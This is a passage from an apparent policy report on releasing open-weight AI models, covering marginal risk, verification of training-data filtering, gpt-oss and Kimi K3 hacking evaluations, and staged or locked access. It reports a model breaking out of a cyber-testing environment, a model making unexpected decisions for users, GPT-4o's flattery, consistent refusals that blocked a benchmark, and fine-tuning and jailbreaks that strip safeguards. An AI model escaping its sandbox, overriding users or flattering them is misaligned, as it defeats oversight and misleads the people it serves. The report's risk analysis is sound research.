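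A developer that wants a complete model for vetted customers and a filtered one for release would normally have to train both. Roland and colleagues propose training one model that stores each sensitive subject in its own module, which the developer could delete before publishing the weights. In their tests, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering the data, and better when half the data had no labels.

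### Why a regulator cannot yet confirm that filtering took place

Suppose a law required developers to filter certain biology content out of the training data for any open-weight model. A regulator could question the model and fine-tune it to see how quickly it acquired that knowledge. Neither test would prove that the developer had filtered the data. A model that did badly on them might have gone through unlearning, or might just be bad at biology. The developer could show the regulator a clean dataset, but the regulator would have no way to tell whether the model had also been trained on another one.

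Published descriptions of training data filtering aren't very informative. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, but not how much they removed. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. To confirm filtering, such a proof would have to establish that:

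- the developer committed to a fixed dataset, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data;
- training began with random weights, not with a model that had already learned from something else;
- every later change to the weights came from that dataset and the declared procedure;
- the released weights are the ones this training produced; and
- the dataset contains no hazardous text, under a definition that both sides accept.

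In the most direct method, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and the verifier repeats the training between saves. But repeating all of it means paying for the whole training run again, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, and companies may not want to hand over such revealing records.

Choi and colleagues proposed a check that needs less computation. It uses the fact that models tend to remember data unusually well for a short time after training on it, and it can help show that a model trained on the declared data. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the check doesn't reliably detect undeclared data, which is what a developer would use to get around a filtering rule. Reuel and colleagues add that it can't handle reinforcement learning, in which some of the data is generated during training.

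Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle solve the secrecy problem, because they let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of documents that a hazard classifier flags. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical, and cite a system that takes up to a second for each update of a model with just 10 million parameters. They also cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, who claim in its title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

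Liu and Sharma's system records a compact fingerprint of the model and its data at every update, then repeats a random sample of updates to check them. When it checked 1% of updates, it detected nearly all attempts to add enough undeclared data to matter. It lengthened training by at most 19%. The largest model they tested had 2 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The practical version also assumes that developers can't tamper with a disguised checking program running on their own machines.

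Their system can confirm that a particular text was absent from training, even if the rest of the data stays secret, but it can't confirm that a subject was absent. A regulator could submit a list of forbidden papers and learn that none of them was in the dataset, even though the model had been trained on summaries of them all.

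## How much risk a release adds

Safeguards may not survive a release, and outsiders can't yet confirm what a developer left out of the training data. A decision to publish weights therefore depends heavily on what the model could help people do, and how much of that they could do without it. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk, because many videos already teach it. The risk that a release adds is called its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

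### Marginal, absolute and worst-case risk

Take one kind of harm, such as attacks on hospital networks. Let R₀ be the harm to expect over the next few years if a developer keeps its weights private, and R₁ the harm to expect if it publishes them. The marginal risk M is:

$$M = R_1 - R_0$$

R₁ on its own is the absolute risk. If equally dangerous models are already on the internet, R₁ may be high while M is close to zero. M can also be negative, because a release might help hospitals more than it helps their attackers.

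How much risk a release adds depends on what people would use instead. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but none compared with an open-weight model released a month earlier. People who want to defend or stop a release can usually find a baseline that supports their case.

The worst-case risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on what an attacker could turn it into by retraining it, so tests of the published version may be badly misleading. In OpenAI's tests, a near-final version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and made it better at biology, it scored higher than human experts. TamperBench measures how easily such refusals can be removed, but not how much damage the altered model could then do.

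The most direct way to estimate what a model adds is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites two studies that found language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. Those results are now old, and in July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as capable enough to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

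### A framework for comparing risks

Kapoor and colleagues' paper did much to establish marginal risk as the standard. The team of 25 included people at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all had a stake in open models, as well as academics and policy researchers. They borrowed from the way computer security specialists analyse threats, and proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
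2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A study of biological weapons, for example, showed that open-weight models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. But the same information was on the internet, so the study alone did not show that the models made an attack more likely. The researchers added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

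They worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers had used automated tools for this for years, there was no evidence that anyone had done it successfully with an open-weight model, and defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems.

The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, where they found considerable marginal risk. Before open image models existed, people made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used earlier techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But anyone with some skill can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share the tuned model, people with no skill can use it on a laptop or even a phone. Companies with closed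 image generators can enforce guardrails against this. By early 2024, several incidents had already harmed people.

Casper and colleagues' finding about synthetic child sexual abuse material, mentioned earlier, also concerns open image models. Neither kind of abuse required a frontier model, so a release policy that covers only the most capable language models would miss the best-documented damage from open weights so far. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally no longer feasible to stop the underlying image models from spreading, but they supported crackdowns on versions tailored for abuse and on the distribution of the images.

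Evidence about language models is thinner. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found open-weight models tuned for malicious tasks, but we can't infer from a model's existence what anyone achieved with it.

The framework's low estimate for software flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions were reasonable in early 2024, but they look less likely to hold now that models can carry out long attacks by themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 2024 conclusion as a finding about the models of 2026.

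Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. It also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to measure a release's risk beforehand is still Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss, the source of the data-filtering comparison in the previous section. OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI itself, because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a high level of that ability.

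The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some care the model lost none of its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

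OpenAI compared the results with those of two kinds of model. A version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests represented what an attacker might get from a closed service by evading its safeguards. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, represented what was already free to download.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, its average was similar to o3's and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528's.

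The comparison with open-weight models was less clear. On most tests, at least one of the three came close to gpt-oss. The exception was a new test built from unpublished procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. Both the original and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models. This is some reason for concern, because a model can't do well on unpublished procedures just by having read them. Even so, every model scored below the 36.4% that OpenAI treated as a strong expert's score.

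In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the hacking exercises, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on good ideas too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching for flaws offline might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably expose the attacker.

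OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI had assessed both absolute risk (the model was below the threshold) and marginal risk (it did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do).

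The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss would have been larger if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found both competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But the comparison with other open-weight models made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and so compared the worst case for its own model with a milder case for the others.

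METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered urgent. In the urgent one that OpenAI did not adopt, METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, and that it had fixed those for biology in advance, but it did not publish them. Outsiders can repeat the comparison with other open-weight models, but without the thresholds they can't check how close gpt-oss came to High capability.

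METR's review was also limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text it published. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider a better-resourced group, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

Despite these faults, few developers have done anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria for tests that fit the particular risks of open weights, and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. Casper co-wrote the review, so it isn't fully independent of the 2025 audit described earlier, but it covers far more models. Tse and colleagues likewise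 find that most evaluations don't compare a model systematically with existing tools. Developers who say their release adds little risk are therefore often relying on an untested assumption.

### When every release adds only a little

The usual defence of an open-weight release is that similar models are already open. A malicious person who can't download the new model will download one of those instead, so keeping it private would deprive honest users of it without protecting anyone. This argument can be sound for any single release.

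It works less well for a series of releases. Let M₁ be the marginal risk of the first release compared with the world before it, M₂ that of the second compared with the world after the first, and so on. The total increase after n releases is the sum:

$$R_n - R_0 = M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_n$$

If a rule allows any release whose marginal risk is below some small amount ε, ten releases can together add nearly 10ε of risk, and a hundred can add nearly 100ε. The rule sets no limit on total risk, because each release raises the baseline used to judge the next.

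Something like this happened with hacking ability in 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several open-weight models on CVE-Bench, which measures how well a model can exploit real flaws in web applications. The last column compares each model with the best earlier model in the table.

| Model | Released | Tasks solved | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
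| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7% | – |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0% | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2% | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 36.7% | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5% | 8.3 |

No release improved on the best earlier model by as much as ten points, and one did not improve on it at all, but the best score nearly doubled in ten months. That rise closed about 60% of the gap between DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, which solved 66.7%. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, the kind of finding a developer could use to justify a release.

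These figures are only a rough guide. On a second hacking test, Cybench, gpt-oss did best of the five models and Kimi K2 Thinking only matched DeepSeek V3.1. A model that solves twice as many test problems also doesn't necessarily do twice as much harm. Not all steps between releases are small. UK AISI and CAISI found that in a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got about 50% further on average than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier.

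A related problem arises when several developers have similar models. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model of about the same ability, and all release them in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference because the other four would have been enough, even though the five releases together created all of the added risk. The argument from marginal risk therefore supports every release, and only an agreement or an outside rule could prevent the result.

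One reply is that the weights will come out anyway, and a single developer can only affect when. There is something to this, and it suggests a better measure. If h is the expected monthly harm from having a model of a certain ability freely available, and Δt is the number of months before somebody else would have published an equivalent, then roughly:

$$M \approx h \times \Delta t$$

A model released three months before its nearest rival adds about three months of harm. That may be trivial for a model that writes slightly better scam emails, but it might be far too much for one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, particularly if defenders needed that time. The length of the lead, Δt, is a forecast, and the developer has an interest in estimating it to be short. The release may also prompt rivals to publish sooner, in which case holding back would delay the harm for longer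 than the forecast suggests.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their own argument, which is that a series of open-weight releases could push abilities to a high or critical level without any clear jump. They therefore urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute threshold would prevent this gradual rise, as long as developers keep it unchanged when a rival crosses it. A developer could also compare each new model with those from a fixed date, so that the comparison shows the total effect of many small increases.

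Tse and colleagues propose basing scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuing monitoring, while one at the same level needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. They also want developers to retest after any material change in training, tools or form of release. They warn that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm will follow. In their example, DeepSeek-R1, better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around the model's refusals, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals further.

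### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. This lag gives defenders time to prepare, and it roughly indicates how fast the baseline for marginal risk is moving.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models lagged behind closed models in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, a range based on two kinds of test. It estimated the lag by finding earlier closed models that scored about the same as each open-weight model.

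For the shorter figure, the Institute used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, at four levels of difficulty. Someone with a technical background could usually solve the 18 tasks at the easiest level, while the eight at the hardest would typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

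The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main simulation, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the Institute thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The Institute considers these comparisons weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

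A release can also add risk by making an existing ability cheaper, which a comparison of abilities doesn't show. An attacker who can do the same task for a small fraction of the price can try it against many more targets. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures are again based on advertised prices.

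The estimated lag covers only hacking, and the Institute says its results don't support conclusions about other fields, such as biology. The estimate may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. It is also based on how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the Institute had seen. Open-weight models had not yet matched those jumps when the Institute published its estimate, and the lag behind earlier models can't be used to predict how long that would take.

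### What testers found in Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face four days later, according to Forkast.

On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. All 41 tasks involve flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

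Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done this before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in.

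The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on one benchmark, and ten attempts, with one success, are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The simulated network had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had deliberately built in. TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. Getting from step 11 to step 17 may therefore be a bigger advance than it sounds.

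The marginal risk this implies depends on the baseline. Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, and on this network it could sometimes do what only closed models had done before. It was well behind the best closed models, but a malicious person has to get past their safeguards, so the relevant comparison is with what those models will actually do for that person.

How much risk a release adds depends partly on the safeguards of existing closed models, which vary a great deal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Compared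 with Opus 4.7, an open-weight model without safeguards may add a lot of risk even if it is a few months behind. The article also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A release adds less risk when almost anyone can jailbreak the closed alternative, at least until the company fixes the problem. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 against assuming that closed releases are safer without checking how good their defences are.

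Later tests have to account for Kimi K3 now existing in more than one form. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model in August both on Moonshot's own service, with a filter, and as the official weights on another company's machines, without one. The comparison is useful because the second form is closer to what an attacker would use. But the model reasoned before answering only in the first set-up, so any difference in the results could come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

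### What people gain from open weights

If a release is judged only by the harm it adds beyond existing open models, its benefits should be judged the same way. A company that publishes a near-copy of an existing open model can say that it adds almost no risk, but it can't then claim credit for everything people do with open models. The best case for a new release is that it lets people do useful things that earlier open models couldn't do, or could do only at higher cost or under worse terms.

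Research is probably the strongest example. Scientists need a model's weights to study its internal workings and test the effects of modifying it, and a downloaded copy lets them repeat an experiment years later. Some research also needs a model without the usual safety measures. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive comments, which most closed models would suppress. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute relies on open weights for some of its work. For research, a newer model adds something that an older one can't, because findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones.

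Some studies need the training data as well as the weights, and few developers publish that data. A developer could also give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them. That would provide part of this benefit, though probably not to a student or a critic whom the company would rather not help.

Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' or customers' records to anyone else, and it can train the model on those records. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model performs nearly as well as o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic conversations about health, and suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where money is short and privacy matters. A model can serve this purpose without being the best available, so many hospitals would lose little if the most dangerous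 new models stayed closed, provided that useful ones remained open.

Open models also increase competition. A start-up can build a product on one without paying to train its own, and customers who dislike a supplier's prices can switch to another supplier of the same model. Honest businesses benefit as much as criminals from the difference in price between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5. Kapoor and colleagues add that if many organisations adapt different models in different ways, one flaw is less likely to affect them all. They also note that open models do little to reduce the concentration of power among chip makers, and that their developers see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

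A less tangible benefit of open models is that people can change what the models will say to suit their own purposes, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this for every user. An open model isn't necessarily neutral when it is released. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. With the weights, other developers can at least study this slant and try to train it out. But people can also train out a model's refusal to help with malware, and nobody has found a reliable way to allow the first kind of change while preventing the second.

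Defence against hackers is the most disputed benefit. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after its intrusion in July 2026, when American closed models would not fully help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

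Both have a point. The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder a victim when it most needs help, and that having an unrestricted model available can help. But Hugging Face is one of the most technically skilled companies in the industry and knows how to run a very large model, while a small hospital probably has no one who does. The incident also doesn't show that open weights were the only solution, because a closed model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders could have done the same job if Hugging Face had already had access to one.

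Most of a model's benefits grow with the number of people who use it, and so does the risk of scams and abusive images. In their first months on Hugging Face, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, so it probably did much less good than either. But a catastrophic attack needs only one capable group, so a model may carry nearly as much of that risk with very few users as with many.

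## Staged and partial access before full release

A developer unsure how much risk a release would add can let people use the model before giving them a copy. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop at any point before the weights are public. Other schemes deliberately stop short of full release, giving users only part of the model or a copy that runs only under certain conditions.

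### Structured access

Much of the thinking behind these schemes goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). AI researchers at the time were debating which models, code and methods to publish. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, because a model is a tool as well as information. People can use the tool through a website without having a copy of the file, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

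Structured access combines use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what, with modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those limits. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could keep medical text out of the training data or turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. These use controls would do little on their own, because a customer with the weights could train the model on medical text or pass it to someone the developer had turned away.

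Shevlane argued that publishing a carefully chosen part of a model can't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT, withholding the final piece of code that produces text because they were worried about offensive output. This made the model useless to people who couldn't replace the code, while anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

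Shevlane thought structured access could work on users' own machines but was much better suited to the cloud, where a developer can later change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. Shevlane also mentions methods for making a downloaded model immune to fine-tuning. Judging by later outside tests of tamper resistance, that was too optimistic.

### What a developer can learn and take back at each stage

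| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model does in the developer's own tests, including after deliberate tampering | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected testers | Flaws that outside specialists know to look for | All access |
| Public service | How large numbers of people use and misuse the model | All access, and it can repair the model for everyone |
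| Fine-tuning service | What people try to turn the model into, and which safeguards their training weakens | All access, including to the altered versions |
| Gated download | How the model runs elsewhere, and whatever recipients choose to report | New downloads only; it can ask recipients to delete their copies but can't make sure they do |
| Open weights | What users publish or tell it | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

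The fine-tuning service is the last stage at which a developer can fully withdraw a model. After the first outside download, withdrawal depends on the honesty and security of everyone who has a copy, and after public release it is no longer possible. Even a full withdrawal only ends access to the model. A fraudster keeps the scam emails the model has already written, and a rival developer keeps the answers already collected for distillation.

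A developer usually learns more from wider access, because the public uses a model in ways that testers don't think of. OpenAI's testers, for example, passed the version of GPT-4o whose flattery became obvious within days of launch. But a developer can run some of the most useful tests without outsiders. It has the weights from the start, so it can fine-tune its own model to be as dangerous as possible before anyone else sees it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues recount that OpenAI also postponed that release, citing safety concerns, so what happens at the first stage can change the release date.

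Companies that offer fine-tuning on a closed model have reason to filter out harmful training data. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using the service to prepare for an open release would usually want to allow such data, to learn what people will do once they have the weights. They argue that malicious customers would then have little incentive to disguise their data. That may be true of careless customers, but a patient one who knows that the weights will be public in a month has no reason to use a logged service.

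### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

Stages describe how access to one model widens over time. Özcan and colleagues address a different problem, which is how far each model should be allowed to go. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and sketch four levels of access:

- Open download would remain appropriate for most models, provided that an assessment under a credible standard finds the risk low.
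- A sandbox would let researchers and developers experiment with a model without receiving its weights. It is meant for broader, lower-risk work.
- Verified download would be for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific benefits. Only researchers with credentials could get the weights, and they would have to meet security standards. The precedents are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which control access to biomedical data in this way.
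- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these, so most of the world would have no access to them. Özcan and colleagues think this would be easier to justify if governments, safety institutes and technical experts agreed on it.

Özcan and colleagues favour safety cases, which are structured arguments that link precise claims about a system's safety to supporting evidence. Government-backed AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and document how to test for them, and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help to define the threats. Developers would prepare a plan for staged release and pay for the gates, including the monitoring and infrastructure. All of this was voluntary when Özcan and colleagues wrote, and one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. Unless governments make the standards binding,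 each developer still decides whether its model is safe enough to release.

Even experts would find it hard to agree on thresholds. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that existing systems still required a lot of biological expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Two institutes that relied on different reports might set very different thresholds.

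The order of the tiers is also odd. A model too risky for open download could go to vetted researchers as a file, a step nobody can reverse, while lower-risk experiments happen in a sandbox that the developer can close. It would make more sense to use the sandbox by default for the riskiest models and allow downloads only for research that can't be done any other way. The comparison with medical databases is also imperfect, because a leaked health record mainly harms the person it describes, while anyone with enough hardware can use a leaked model.

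### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on Thursday 16 July 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI, 2026). It explained that it was working out technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers, and set no safety condition. By 20 July, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). The British and American government testers published their assessment on Thursday 23 July. Moonshot released the weights on schedule the following Monday (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026), leaving one full working day between the assessment and the release.

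Eleven days is long enough to find flaws that show up in ordinary use. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o in about three days. Moonshot already knew of one such flaw at launch: K3 sometimes made unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. It advised customers to give the model stricter instructions. Moonshot could have added those instructions for everyone on its own service, but once the weights were out, each user had to add them. The eleven days were also long enough for the government testers to establish roughly how good K3 was at hacking and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

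UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and the assessment did not cover biology. Axios pointed out in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that outside developers couldn't inspect or modify K3 until they had the weights. Before then, they couldn't find out how it would behave after tampering. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, acknowledged in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that tests of a hosted model's refusals reveal little about this. Some findings also came too late. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 7 August, eleven days after the weights became public, that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment.

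A longer stage would have helped with some of this, but the bigger problem is that Moonshot had announced a release date without setting any condition for release. A test can affect a release only if some result would change the decision. For the eleven days to affect the decision, Moonshot would have had to settle several things before 16 July, starting with what to compare K3 with. The assessment would have stopped the release if the rule had been to hold back any model clearly better at hacking than existing open-weight models, but K3 would have passed easily if the rule had covered only models better than the best closed ones.

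The rule would also have to cover unclear results. Suppose Moonshot had promised to hold back a model that could complete the testers' simulated network attack more than 25% of the time. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which at the 95% confidence level is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. Four successes in forty attempts would have lowered the upper limit to about 24%, just below the promised threshold. The developer benefits from testing as little as possible if unclear results allow release, but has a good reason to help testers make thirty more attempts if they require delay.

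Finally, the tests would have to include a deliberately tampered-with version of the model and leave time to act on the results. K3's whole hosted stage included only about seven working days, whereas OpenAI allowed 14 for acting on METR's advice about gpt-oss.

Moonshot came closer to a rule with its next model. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would push the absolute limit of AI hacking ability any further, as AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This sets a baseline but includes no test or outside judge. The baseline is permissive because it would allow an open-weight model to match the best closed one, whose public version has filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy of the open model lacks. It also rises whenever a closed developer makes progress.

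Moonshot AI again announced the release date in advance. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of further training. The cuts to the new model's cyberattack material therefore probably affected only what the further training added, and Moonshot could do nothing about the K3 weights that people had been downloading since July.

### Split, locked and encrypted models

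A developer can also give users part of a model, or a whole model that they can't run freely. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this as possible stages before full release.

In a split deployment, the user's device runs some of the model's layers (the successive steps of its calculation) and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can end access by switching off its part. Splitting a language model makes it slower, because every token requires a round trip between device and server. If each round trip takes a twentieth of a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. Users may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, or train substitutes for them, by studying their inputs and outputs. Attackers can easily do this when the hidden part is small. Hiding more of the model should make it harder, but then the developer has to do more of the computing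 and the result is closer to an ordinary closed service. Researchers don't yet know how much of a frontier model a developer would need to hide.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which check for authorization before running it. Conventional software already uses similar locks. But users would need specialised hardware, and someone would have to maintain the certificate system as models and chips change. Casper and colleagues think the cost could be prohibitive for developers with few resources, and that the method could be useful in niche applications at best. The lock also has to work on every chip, because anyone who extracts the weights from one can publish an unlocked copy.

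The last method uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting inputs for it. Users could do the heavy computing themselves, but every request would first have to go through the developer, who could refuse it. That requirement would remove much of the privacy that attracts hospitals and banks to open weights. The method is also far from practical, because existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 28,000 times larger.

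Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, a related method that might encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with the right key can modify the model. They consider the method early-stage. Anyone with the key could presumably share it, much as they could share the weights.

### Who can afford to wait, and what can go wrong

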